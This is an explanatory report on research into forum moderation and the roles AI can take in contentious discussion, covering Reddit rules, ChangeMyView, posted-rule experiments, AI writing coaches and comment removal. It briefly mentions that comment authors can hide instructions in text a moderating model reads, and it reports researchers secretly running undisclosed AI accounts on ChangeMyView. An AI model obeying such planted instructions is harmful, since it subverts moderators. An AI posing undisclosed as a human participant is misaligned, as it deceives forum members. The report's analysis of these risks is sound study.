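# What research on forum moderation implies for AI in contentious public discussion

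## Contentious online discussion and the work of moderators

Contentious deliberation is discussion in which people who disagree on a public question exchange reasons. It includes two neighbours arguing over a planned bus lane and thousands of strangers arguing over gun control on a website. In a town meeting, a chair keeps order and people can see who is speaking. Online, most discussion is written, many participants use pseudonyms, and anyone can join partway through. Online forums still need someone to keep order, and many rely on unpaid volunteers to do it.

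Moderation means setting and enforcing the rules of a discussion space by guiding participants, removing or ranking content, or excluding people. Facilitation means steering a discussion while it runs, by inviting people to speak, asking questions or summarising, without removing anything. AI systems now do some of both.

### How a forum is organised

Most research on moderation has been done on Reddit, a US site that hosts many separate communities, called subreddits. Reddit suits researchers because its discussions are mostly public, anyone could download archives of them for years, and each community makes its own rules, which researchers can compare. In March 2026, Reddit reported more than 100,000 active communities and 127 million daily users.

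A member starts a thread by posting text, a link or a picture. Others comment under the post or under one another's comments, so a busy thread has many branches. A comment directly under the post is called a top-level reply. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes help determine what later readers see first.

Reddit's staff enforce a sitewide content policy, while the users who create and maintain each community write and enforce its own rules, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a filing under a California law. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) examined 100 popular subreddits and found that the number of rules ranged from none to fifteen. Of these communities, 87 required respect for other members, 79 required posts to stay on topic, and 22 discouraged divisive material, with rules such as "No controversial posts". Discouraging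 divisive material works well for a forum on a topic like houseplants, but it is harder to moderate a forum that invites argument and still wants it to be civil.

A community's written rules rest on its norms, the shared expectations, written or not, about how members should behave. Once a norm becomes a rule, it tends to stay one. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) traced the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that rulebooks grow easily and seldom shrink. Rules on enforcement changed most, while rules on harassment and civility changed comparatively little. This suggests to the researchers that communities find it harder to work out how to regulate behavior than to decide what to regulate.

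No volunteer team can read everything, so members report comments they think break a rule, and the reports go into a queue for a moderator to review. Most large subreddits also use AutoModerator, a program that moderators configure. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that it usually matches particular words, phrases or patterns. It can catch a slur in a fraction of a second, but a list of words can't distinguish a person who uses the slur from one who quotes it to complain about it.

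### ChangeMyView

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded the subreddit r/ChangeMyView in January 2013 as a place for argument. Researchers have studied it ever since because it is strictly moderated and visibly marks when someone has been persuaded.

A member posts a view that they hold but accept may be wrong. The post must explain the reasoning in at least 500 characters (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016, *Winning Arguments*), and the poster must reply to challengers within three hours. Top-level replies must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question, so simple agreement does not qualify (The Next Web, 2019). Rule 2 forbids rudeness and hostility. Moderators remove a hostile comment "even if the rest of it is solid", and provocation is no defence (*Thread With Caution*, 2022).

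Moderators enforce all this by hand. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that they removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. They do not remove comments for the opinions expressed, commenters can appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. The discussion is civil by internet standards, though not entirely. Of 47 members who answered a survey in *Thread With Caution*, 26 called incivility on the forum noticeable but not too big a problem, and eight thought it a pretty big problem or worse.

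When a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how the view changed. A program, the DeltaBot, confirms the award and keeps a table of who has earned the most. In one thread that Tan and colleagues reproduce, the poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they are not reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. Another described the danger of slow and fast cars sharing a road. The two replies used much the same vocabulary, but only one earned a delta. Such threads are useful to researchers because they can compare two attempts to change the same person's mind about the same claim, with the outcome marked by that person.

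Most posters on ChangeMyView keep their view. The forum also attracts people who are willing to be argued with, and *Change My View?* (2026) reports that polarising political topics are under-represented in the widely used 2016 collection of its threads. A method that works there may therefore fail on a forum whose members want to win the argument.

### What counts as a productive discussion

"Productive" can mean several things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

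Civility is the easiest quality to measure. A classifier such as Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, can process millions of comments, giving each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. But a single score combines different kinds of incivility. *A Crisis of Civility?*, an analysis of more than 40 million Reddit comments, separates vulgarity, name-calling, aspersion and stereotypes. Swearing about a tax, for example, differs from calling its supporter a parasite. Conversations in that data that began uncivil tended to get worse.

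Rule compliance is the share of comments that respect the forum's own rules. The number of removed comments is an imperfect measure of it, because that number also rises when moderators work harder. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) therefore offers a method for estimating how much content breaks norms that are common across Reddit, such as those against misogyny and hate speech.

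Breadth of participation covers how many people take part, how evenly they share the talking, and whether newcomers come back. Deliberative quality is the extent to which participants give reasons, reply to one another, and show respect and openness. Researchers often score it with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates. Human coders read each contribution and mark, among other things, whether it gives no reason, a reason not clearly linked to its conclusion, or a full justification. Coding is slow, so samples are usually small.

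Researchers also measure opinion change, using surveys before and after a discussion or, on ChangeMyView, deltas. *Change My View?* distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who qualify it and those who merely concede a good point, but a delta is a yes-or-no mark and does not separate them. The poster alone decides whether to award one, so many small shifts probably go unmarked. A change of mind is also not always an improvement, since bad arguments can persuade people.

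These measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical thread shows. Suppose a member proposes closing the town's main street to cars. In a polite version of the thread, six people call it a lovely idea, thank one another for sharing, and agree that everyone is entitled to an opinion. In a heated version, a single critic replies that only an idiot would propose this without asking the bus company, because the diversion would add ten minutes to the route that serves the hospital. The poster snaps back that the critic has obviously never pushed a pram down that street, points to three injuries there last year, and then admits that buses should be exempt.

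A toxicity classifier would rate the polite thread excellent and the heated one poor, while coders looking for reasons in the comments would rank the heated one higher. The polite thread has more participants, but only the heated one changed anyone's mind. Both would have problems under ChangeMyView's rules, because the six pleasant replies don't challenge anything and the critic's comment breaks Rule 2, even though it contains the argument that persuaded the poster.

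*Unintended Politics* compares nearly three thousand Reddit comments on mass shootings and gun control. Discussions that became political by accident contained opinions on policy more often than deliberately political ones did, but the level of incivility was the same in both. Measuring incivility alone would have missed this difference. Srinivasan and colleagues sensibly tracked rule-breaking, toxic language, persuasion and activity separately.

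### The jobs an AI can take

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, which can read, judge and write messages. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions reliably enough to be useful. The user gives the model a prompt, which is ordinary text containing the instruction and any material the task requires. A moderator's prompt might include the forum's rule against hostility, the thread so far and the newest comment, and ask whether that comment breaks the rule and why. The moderator can change the rule by editing a sentence in the prompt, without retraining the model. However, a small change of wording can change the answer, and the reason the model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. A comment's author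 can also try to hide instructions in the comment, since it is part of the prompt.

Van Koevering and colleagues give an idea of how such judgements compare with people's. Three people sorted a sample of subreddit rules into twelve categories, and the researchers then set the same task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic. It matched the majority's choice 67% of the time. That sounds poor until one looks at the people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement to expect by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three averaged 0.65 with one another, and the model reached 0.62 against their majority. (Matching a majority is probably a little easier than matching one other person, so the figures are not quite like for like.)

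In a discussion, an AI can take any of these jobs:

- A coach comments on a draft before its writer posts it. The tool in *Thread With Caution* did this kind of work on ChangeMyView, helping members to notice tension in a conversation.
- An AI moderator decides, or advises on, whether content or people may stay. In Reddit's new Rules Hub, a language model checks posts against the intent of a community's written rules, and the human moderators choose whether a suspected violation goes to their queue or disappears automatically. Horne reported in August 2026 that moderators from more than 700 communities had tried it, and that Reddit did not yet think it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones.
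- An AI facilitator steers a discussion without power to remove anything. It might ask a quiet member for an opinion, or sum up where two sides actually differ.
- A drafter takes what opposing sides have written and proposes a statement that both might accept.
- An AI participant posts arguments of its own, disclosed as AI or not. In 2025 ChangeMyView's moderators revealed that researchers had secretly run such accounts there.

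Mistakes do more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A writer can ignore a coach's bad advice, but a wrongful removal silences someone, and the other members may never know what they missed. A drafter can quietly leave out a minority's main objection. An undisclosed AI participant deceives people even when its arguments are sound.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about what moderation achieves varies widely in strength. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment. For example, a moderator could toss a coin for each new thread and pin the rules to the top if it landed heads. With enough threads, the two groups would be similar apart from the pinned rules, so a clear difference in behaviour would have to come from the rules or from chance, and statistics can estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

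Random assignment is not always acceptable in moderation research. Srinivasan and colleagues refused to delete ChangeMyView comments at random, partly on ethical grounds. They instead ran a quasi-experiment, which uses a comparison that already exists, and relied on the hours that often pass before a moderator deletes a comment. Fang and colleagues followed 967 subreddits for about a year and a half, during which 487 changed their rules, and examined how discussion shifted with the changes. The researchers were surprised to find that members interacted more when a community put more emphasis on restricting content. Following the same community over time rules out many differences between subreddits as explanations. But moderators change rules for a reason, such as a sudden influx of newcomers, and that reason may itself alter the discussion.

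Vargo and Hopp (2025), in *Incivility in Reddit's Top Political and News Subreddits*, studied twenty busy communities and found more civility where moderation policies and their enforcement were stronger. They had reported a similar pattern in a conference paper, *Incivility on Popular Politics and News Subreddits* (2023), which covered 127,870 posts and nearly 2.6 million comments from June 2021 to June 2022. Most of that material was civil. The incivility was mainly in the comments and consisted more of insults and profanity than of anything more serious, and uncivil posts drew only slightly more engagement. In *Code Reddit*, a news piece from CU Boulder, where both men teach, Vargo summarized the main result as "The more rules that are in a community, the better quality of communication". This result is a correlation, so it does not show that more rules cause better communication.

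The finding does not show that a forum should write more rules. Van Koevering and colleagues found that a community's size is the strongest predictor of whether it adopts rules, so a subreddit with many rules is likely to be big, perhaps with more moderators and better filters, and any of those could affect how people behave. Culture could also matter. Vargo says that some communities encourage incivility, and members who enjoy insulting the other side are unlikely to vote for a rule against it. In the 2023 data, subreddits with a clear political in-group had more insults and more attacks on people's identity. Also, if moderators delete the worst comments before a researcher collects the thread, strict communities will look civil whatever their members write.

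The millions of comments provide only limited evidence about the effects of rules, because the rules differ between subreddits and there are only twenty subreddits. Finding out whether a rule makes people more civil requires showing it to some people and not others.

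## Showing the rules and guiding people before they post

People who comment in a large forum for the first time have often not read its rules. They work out what is acceptable from what they can see, which is mostly other people's comments. Pinning the rules to the top of the thread lets them see the rules as well.

Psychologists call a belief about what other people approve of an injunctive norm, and a belief about what they actually do a descriptive norm. A "No litter" sign conveys an injunctive norm, while a pavement covered in wrappers conveys a fairly strong descriptive one. The two can also conflict on a forum. A newcomer who sees a rule against insults above forty insults has to decide whether the rule or the comments better show what the forum accepts.

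A posted rule could change how people write, because a newcomer who knows that moderators delete jokes may write something serious instead. It could also change who writes, since people who came to joke may leave and people who expected abuse may decide the forum looks safe enough to try. Theory doesn't settle whether overall participation rises or falls. Rules make commenting more complicated, which puts people off, but people may also prefer to comment in a forum that someone looks after.

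### The r/science experiment

In 2016, r/science, Reddit's forum for discussing research, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly half of all newcomers' comments. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a 29-day experiment he ran with them. A bot posted a message at the top of randomly chosen threads. The message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice. It ended, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, with "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators changed the forum's code so that they could not tell which threads carried the message, since knowing might have affected what they removed.

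The main analysis covers 2,190 threads about journal articles, with 18,264 comments from newcomers. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, meaning that moderators left it up. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. Newcomers also posted 70% more comments on average when the message was shown, so visible rules did not scare people away from these threads.

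However, the message did not reduce the moderators' workload. If a set of threads without the message attracts 100 newcomer comments, moderators remove about 48. With the message, the same threads attract about 170, and moderators remove about 67, even though a larger share of the comments follow the rules. Readers get roughly twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers, but moderators remove 40% more. Compliance would have had to reach about 72% for removals to stay level.

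The recorded removals are consistent with this calculation. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias found that posting the rules increased total comment removals in ordinary threads by 36.1%, including those by AutoModerator. A moderator judging the message by the number of removals would have concluded that it had backfired.

That earlier analysis also included 24 question-and-answer threads with prominent scientists, where the effects were the opposite. Newcomers' comments fell by 65.5% and removals by 28.6%. The message in those threads was longer, did not mention the number of moderators, and told students and academics how to display their credentials, which may have made everyone else think the thread wasn't for them. It may also have put off people who post in busy threads to collect upvotes, in which case losing them might be an improvement. Matias had not planned this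 comparison, and it covered only 24 threads, so the explanation is uncertain. But the result is a good reason to test a particular message in a particular kind of thread before relying on it.

The bot could observe only people who commented, so the experiment can't show whether posting the rules improved newcomers' behavior or attracted better-behaved newcomers who would otherwise have stayed away. The difference is important for knowing whether posted rules teach people anything, though it hardly matters to a moderator who wants a good thread. Compliance is also broader than civility, because a harmless joke breaks the rules of r/science just as a slur does.

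A later experiment used the same bot to encourage a behaviour rather than discourage one. It covered 840 posts that linked to tabloid sites on r/worldnews, a news forum with 14.8 million subscribers, from November 2016 to January 2017. Some posts got a note encouraging readers to link to further evidence, others got a note that also encouraged them to downvote unreliable articles, and the rest got no note. Without a note, about 3.5% of comments contained a link, and the two notes raised this by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. The number of comments with links roughly doubled, because the notes also drew more comments overall. A link is only a rough sign of evidence, since people can link to poor sources, but the result suggests that moderators can ask for better arguments as well as forbid bad behaviour.

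### Civility reminders without enforcement

Political argument is the setting that matters most here, and neither forum quite matches it. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 people in the United States to six private subreddits created for the study. The groups discussed 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. Two groups received stricter automatic filters and reminders to "stay civil, respectful, and on topic" and to avoid harassment and offensive language. In two others, members earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. The remaining two groups had neither intervention.

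Accounts of the result conflict. The abstract of the preprint, *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions*, states that emphasising norms "unexpectedly increased toxicity". TU Dresden, one of the universities involved, repeated this in a notice, *New Paper* (2025), a day after publication. But the published abstract reports no effects from the civility norm.

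The claims partly concern different outcomes. The preprint's claim is about the toxicity of comments, as scored by the Perspective classifier. The published abstract mentions the norm reminders when discussing how unevenly members shared the commenting. The body of the published paper reports that the reminders neither made participation more equal nor reduced toxicity, and that they produced no detectable change in political attitudes. *Inequalities in online discourse*, another press account, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, matches the paper.

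The published version is the one to use, and it does not support the claim that reminders backfire. The result may have changed because the published model accounts for the similarity of comments within a community. With only two reminded communities, one quarrelsome group can make reminders look harmful if the analysis treats every comment as independent. The published estimate is much less certain for the reminded communities than for the paid ones.

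The experiment does not show that reminders are useless. Average toxicity was only 0.11 out of 1, so there was little incivility to reduce, and most participants leaned left and largely agreed with each other. The researchers also did not enforce the norm, apart from excluding one person for posting illegal content. On r/science, the message said moderators would delete certain comments, and they did. Oswald and colleagues think enforcement might have produced the effect they were looking for, which seems plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

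Another large experiment suggests that a reminder alone may not do much. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated newsfeed. Some messages described what others approve of, some described what others do, and the rest appealed to things such as empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content, though describing what others do increased engagement with relatively harmless content.

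#### Who stays silent and who posts most

The findings about participation may be the more useful ones from the six subreddits. Of the 520 members, 331 commented. They averaged 17 comments each, and one person wrote 114. The researchers also surveyed members every week, so they could study people who read the discussions without commenting and who don't appear in most Reddit data.

No demographic trait predicted silence. Silent members were more likely to see the discussion as toxic and polarised, and less likely to see it as respectful, constructive or enjoyable. Among those who did comment, men, people interested in politics and habitual online commenters wrote the most. So did people who thought the group toxic and polarised, which is odd at first sight. Hostility seems to keep some people out while doing little to deter, and perhaps even attracting, the most active members. (Heavy posters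 may also simply have read more and run into more hostility. The data are correlations, so they do not settle which.)

If the people who write most are those least bothered by hostility, newcomers learn a forum's descriptive norms (what members usually do) from an unrepresentative group, and cautious members don't correct that impression because they stay quiet. A reminder about civility has to compete with it. Paying people narrowed the gap in participation, although it remained wide, and few forums can pay their members. Upvotes cost nothing, and members whose comments had collected more upvotes than downvotes were also more likely to comment again the next day.

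### Checking a draft against the rules

People can easily scroll past a message at the top of a thread, but Reddit's Post Guidance feature responds to what they are writing. Moderators set a condition and choose what happens when a draft meets it. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end in a question mark. If someone types a title without one, the site explains the problem and does not let them submit the post. AutoModerator can enforce the same rule, but only by removing the post afterwards, when its author may not understand what went wrong or may have left.

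Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the feature on 97,616 people in 33 subreddits over 63 days. The researchers randomly assigned anyone who opened the posting window on a desktop computer to get guidance or not, and followed each person for 28 days. Two of the researchers worked at Reddit, which makes the feature, but random assignment and the large sample limit how much this could have biased the results.

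| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | +5.8% |
| AutoModerator removals | −34.9% |
| Reports from other users | −9.4% |
| Removals by human moderators | no clear change (+2.7%) |
| Comments received | +28.6% |
| Upvotes received | +36.1% |

People with guidance submitted fewer posts, yet more posts stayed up, because the share that moderators and filters removed fell from 56.5% to 47.3%. The increase in posts that stayed up could be anywhere from barely above zero to about 11%, so it is much less certain than the fall in AutoModerator removals.

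Human moderators, though, removed about as much as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Some people gave up when they saw that their post was not allowed, while others reworded it just enough to pass the filter, so a moderator had to catch it later. Among people who submitted a post, those with guidance had 17.7% more removals by moderators. This comparison is weaker than the main one because guidance had already discouraged some people, and those who pressed on may have been more stubborn to begin with. Still, the increase is what one would expect when people can see exactly what triggers a filter.

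The gains in upvotes and comments would probably be smaller if a forum switched the feature on for everyone. Guided and unguided posts competed for the same readers during the experiment, so guided posts may have drawn some of their extra attention away from unguided ones. People with guidance did not return to the forum more often. The effects were about the same for newcomers as for people who already knew the forum, so the feature probably reminds regulars of rules they forget as well as informing people who have never seen them.

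Most of this concerns formal requirements. Post Guidance matches text patterns, so it can detect a missing question mark but can hardly enforce a rule like "Be kind". The researchers behind it suggest using machine learning for rules that can't be expressed as patterns. Post Guidance also applied to posts, while the incivility that Vargo and Hopp measured in political subreddits was mainly in the comments.

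### AI coaches

The tool in *Thread With Caution* left the wording to the member. Other AI coaches suggest wording, or ask questions before a draft exists.

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat and gave one person in some pairs an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant occasionally suggested ways to reword a message before the person sent it, for instance by acknowledging the other side's point. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Participants rated the chats with an assistant as better, and their views on gun policy did not shift. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the experiment is a poor guide to how good the suggestions would be today. But it did show that people can find an argument more pleasant without changing their position.

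More recent work uses AI to prompt reflection instead of supplying words. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) placed 1,173 people in the United States in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew rather than assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and not to push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

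The groups then talked by text without any AI present, and the researchers scored their messages on a version of the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing, while writing alone did not detectably improve discussion.

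The gain came from groups whose members disagreed, where it reached 0.38 standard deviations over the video. The researchers found no difference in the 88 groups without opposing views. This is encouraging for contentious deliberation, and it makes sense, because preparing people for disagreement is of little use if they don't encounter any.

The chatbot also changed when people reconsidered their views. Before the discussion, 30% of those who used it had shifted their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video watchers. By the end, all three groups had shifted by about the same amount and in the same direction. So the chatbot seems to have led some people to rethink their views earlier, without steering them towards a particular answer.

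The scoring is the weakest part of the study, because the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the reflection and scored the discussions. If seven minutes with the model leads people to write the kind of sentences it rates highly, scores could rise without any improvement that a person would notice. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement. The measure is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong, but the effect is modest, and a slight bias towards coached groups could account for part of it. The evidence would be more convincing if human coders scored a few dozen full discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot.

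Everyone in a group had also received the same preparation. On a real forum, most members would skip a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot, and those who accepted would probably be the ones who needed it least. It is unknown whether one prepared member improves a discussion among unprepared ones. The researchers suggest that even a 30-second version before posting might help, though they tested nothing that short.

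*Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on deliberation. Some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI, which prompted them to set out the arguments supporting their view. In the first experiment, those with extreme positions on gun restrictions related to mental health softened them, compared with people who wrote reflections, got help managing their emotions or had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, which covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, participants with extreme views again softened them, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

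Analysis of the transcripts suggests that people considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not improve. After a month, the effects had only partly persisted, and they barely spread to issues the dialogue had not covered.

Whether softening opinions is good depends on what a forum is for. Softer opinions make compromise easier, but an extreme view is sometimes correct, and a coach that regularly moves people towards the middle affects the outcome of an argument as well as its tone. The effect was strongest among people who were unsure of their position and easily swayed by cues from political elites. Participants who used the coach felt as much in control as those in the other conditions, which is somewhat reassuring, but people who have been steered skilfully might feel in control too. A forum adopting such a coach should probably measure which way opinions move, and on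 which side, before giving it to everyone.

### The writer's voice and what others learn from it

Coaches that ask questions leave the writing to the member, while coaches that suggest wording influence the text itself. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI suggestions lead to more predictable language, shorter sentences and more standard phrases, and that a model with a positive slant makes the writing more positive. Writers feel more in control when the suggestions reflect their own voice.

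Softening the tone of a post can also remove information. Suppose someone in a thread about cutting disability benefits drafts, "You have obviously never had to choose between heating and a wheelchair repair," and an AI assistant suggests, "I see your point, but these cuts could have serious effects on vulnerable people." The suggestion is more civil and would score better on a toxicity classifier, but it drops the writer's strongest point, that they may know about this first-hand. A good assistant would keep the choice between heating and a wheelchair repair and remove the accusation. Current models can do this if instructed to, but instructing them only to make posts polite risks losing such details.

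AI writing assistance can also change how readers see writers and their opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found this effect when 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from leading AI models. Opponents in a discussion may therefore form a somewhat inaccurate impression of each other. Smoother text doesn't necessarily achieve more, either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that after Change.org added an AI writing tool to its petition site in 2023, the wording of petitions changed but their outcomes did not.

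If enough members use a coach, it also changes what everyone else sees. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that political discussion, between opponents as well as between allies, became less hostile as people began writing replies with ChatGPT. Adding polite AI-assisted comments would lower the average hostility by itself, but the analysis suggests that this does not explain the whole decline. People who wrote unaided may also have picked up the milder tone, as one would expect from a descriptive norm. The content of the discussion became more polarised at the same time, because assisted replies tended to lean the same way as the comments they answered. A forum could become more courteous while its members challenge one another less, which would be a net loss for a forum like ChangeMyView.

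Private coaching also hides corrections that other members could learn from. When a moderator explains a removal in public, other people see what the community doesn't allow. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared similar users of r/AskReddit and r/science and found that those who had come across such an explanation later posted more and interacted more with others. If a coach fixes the draft privately, even the writer may learn only to click "accept". Quoting the rule alongside the suggestion would tell the writer what the community expects, but other members would still need to see the rule somewhere, and to see people following it.

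## Removing comments, explaining why and warning the author

Moderators still have to remove many comments even when a forum has posted rules and writing coaches. Removing an abusive comment protects the people who would otherwise have read it. Moderators also hope removal teaches the author to behave better, but that effect is harder to establish.

### From a report to a temporary ban

When a ChangeMyView moderator finds that a reported comment breaks a rule, they replace it with "Comment removed by moderator" and usually reply underneath with the reason and instructions for appealing. Moderators can still read the original unless its author deletes it, so they can reconsider the decision later. A removal also counts as a formal warning. A third warning leads to a temporary ban, and a permanent ban is a further step.

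Srinivasan and colleagues obtained the moderators' records and found that 43 moderators had made the 22,788 removals. About 7% of the people who had ever commented lost at least one comment. Members wrote roughly 4.2 million comments between January 2013 and March 2018, so moderators removed about one in 180. (The true rate was somewhat higher, because removals began only in 2015.)

Many forums skip some of these steps. In 2019, Reddit did not automatically tell people that moderators had removed their post, and the post still appeared on the author's profile, so a removal was easy to miss. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators or filters had removed something they posted, and 42% had not noticed the removal until the researchers wrote to them.

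When a filter removes a post, an appeal may be the first time a person reviews it. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a 2016 discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women. A keyword filter would remove a post that quoted the remark, and its author would have to ask the moderators to reinstate it.

Moderators also disagree about whether to give notice in public. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on the support site for the forum software Discourse, one forum manager argued that public notices humiliate people who have made an honest mistake, and that some of them never forgive it. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ChangeMyView's usual message does not help authors save face, for instance by acknowledging that they might not have known the rule.

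### What removal changed on ChangeMyView

To test whether removal improves behaviour, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the ten comments each author wrote before a removal with the ten written after it, for 2,752 removals. Most of the apparent improvements disappeared when they used a second method, based on the delay before a moderator acts.

| Outcome | Before and after removal | Using the delay |
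|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Fell | Fell |
| Swearing | Fell | No clear effect |
| Deltas won | Rose | No reliable effect |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | Rose | No clear effect |
| Length of comments | Rose | No clear effect |
| Frequency of comments | Rose | Not testable |

The before-and-after comparison is misleading because people tend to break the rules at a bad moment. In the data, authors were breaking the rules more and more often before the removal. Suppose someone gets angrier during an evening's argument about immigration and calls an opponent a fascist. The next day's comments will probably be calmer whether or not a moderator has acted, so measuring from that moment would make almost any response look effective.

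The second method, which the researchers call "delayed feedback", compares only comments made after the offence. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, and some authors kept commenting in the meantime.

Suppose Ana posts an insult at noon, and a moderator removes it and warns her at 3 p.m. She comments elsewhere at 2 p.m. and again at 4 p.m. Only the second comment comes after the warning, but Ana may simply have calmed down by then. The researchers would therefore match her with someone like Ben, who also posted an insult at noon but whose moderator did not act until 5 p.m. Ben also comments at 2 and 4, both times before his warning, so any change between his comments shows the effect of time alone. Subtracting Ben's change from Ana's estimates the effect of the moderator's action.

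The researchers found 775 such pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the same thread as the removal. In both settings, an author's next comment was less likely to break the rules after a removal, while the matched authors showed no similar fall. The matching mattered because an early version of the analysis without it had shown rule-breaking eventually going up.

People whose comments were removed wrote longer comments in the same thread afterward, but so did the matched authors. They also seemed to do better at winning deltas there than the matched authors, but the two groups had already differed on this before the removal, so the comparison is unreliable. The effect on rule-breaking met only a modest standard of statistical significance, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which raises the odds of a chance result. The effect is more believable because it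 appears in both settings and because the before-and-after comparison, which covered different people, found a change in the same direction.

However, the method covers only people who commented both during the gap and after the removal, and they broke the rules more often than other authors whose comments were removed. It compares just one comment before the removal with one after, so it can't show whether any effect lasted, and its failure to detect a drop in swearing is weak evidence that removal never reduces swearing.

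Members who had comments removed left ChangeMyView somewhat more often than other members, even after the researchers accounted for members' earlier activity. Nobody knows whether those who left would have become good contributors, and some may have returned under another name. Although the count of rule violations falls whoever leaves, a forum loses little with a committed troll and more with someone who knows a lot about housing policy and once lost their temper.

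### Automatic removal on Facebook

Software can delete a comment the moment someone posts it, which leaves no gap to study. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, found another way to measure the effect, using 412 million comments that adults in the United States had posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022. (Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.)

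A Facebook classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the software hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it usually deleted the comment and warned the author. Comments scoring just above and just below the deletion threshold are much alike, so if their authors behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason.

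First-time offenders just under the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted during the next week. Deletion lowered this by 0.12, or about half. It also cut the number of comments they wrote by 4.6, from about 13. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect the drop in commenting, but the drop in violations had lasted. People seem to have come back and behaved better, which the ChangeMyView data could not show.

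When a thread had no more than 20 comments at the time of a deletion, other people in it also broke the rules less afterward. Facebook gave them no sign that the comment had existed, so they can't have learned from a notice. The likelier explanation is that they had nothing to retaliate against. After a deletion, these threads also received about 13 fewer comments than similar threads, which received about 28. Some of the missing comments were surely abuse, but people who run a forum for discussion would want to know what the rest were.

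Hiding comments had no clear effect on anyone's later behaviour. Authors may respond to the warning that comes with deletion, although hiding also applied to milder comments. The study covers only threats and incitement, which are easier to recognise as wrong than the sarcasm and name-calling in ordinary political arguments.

### Explanations and fairness

A warning probably works better if the author understands it. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. The explanations often taught them something about the community's norms. However, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* notes in its summary of this work that explanations were also associated with less posting afterwards. The finding comes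 from regression models, so it may partly reflect differences between communities that explain their decisions and those that don't.

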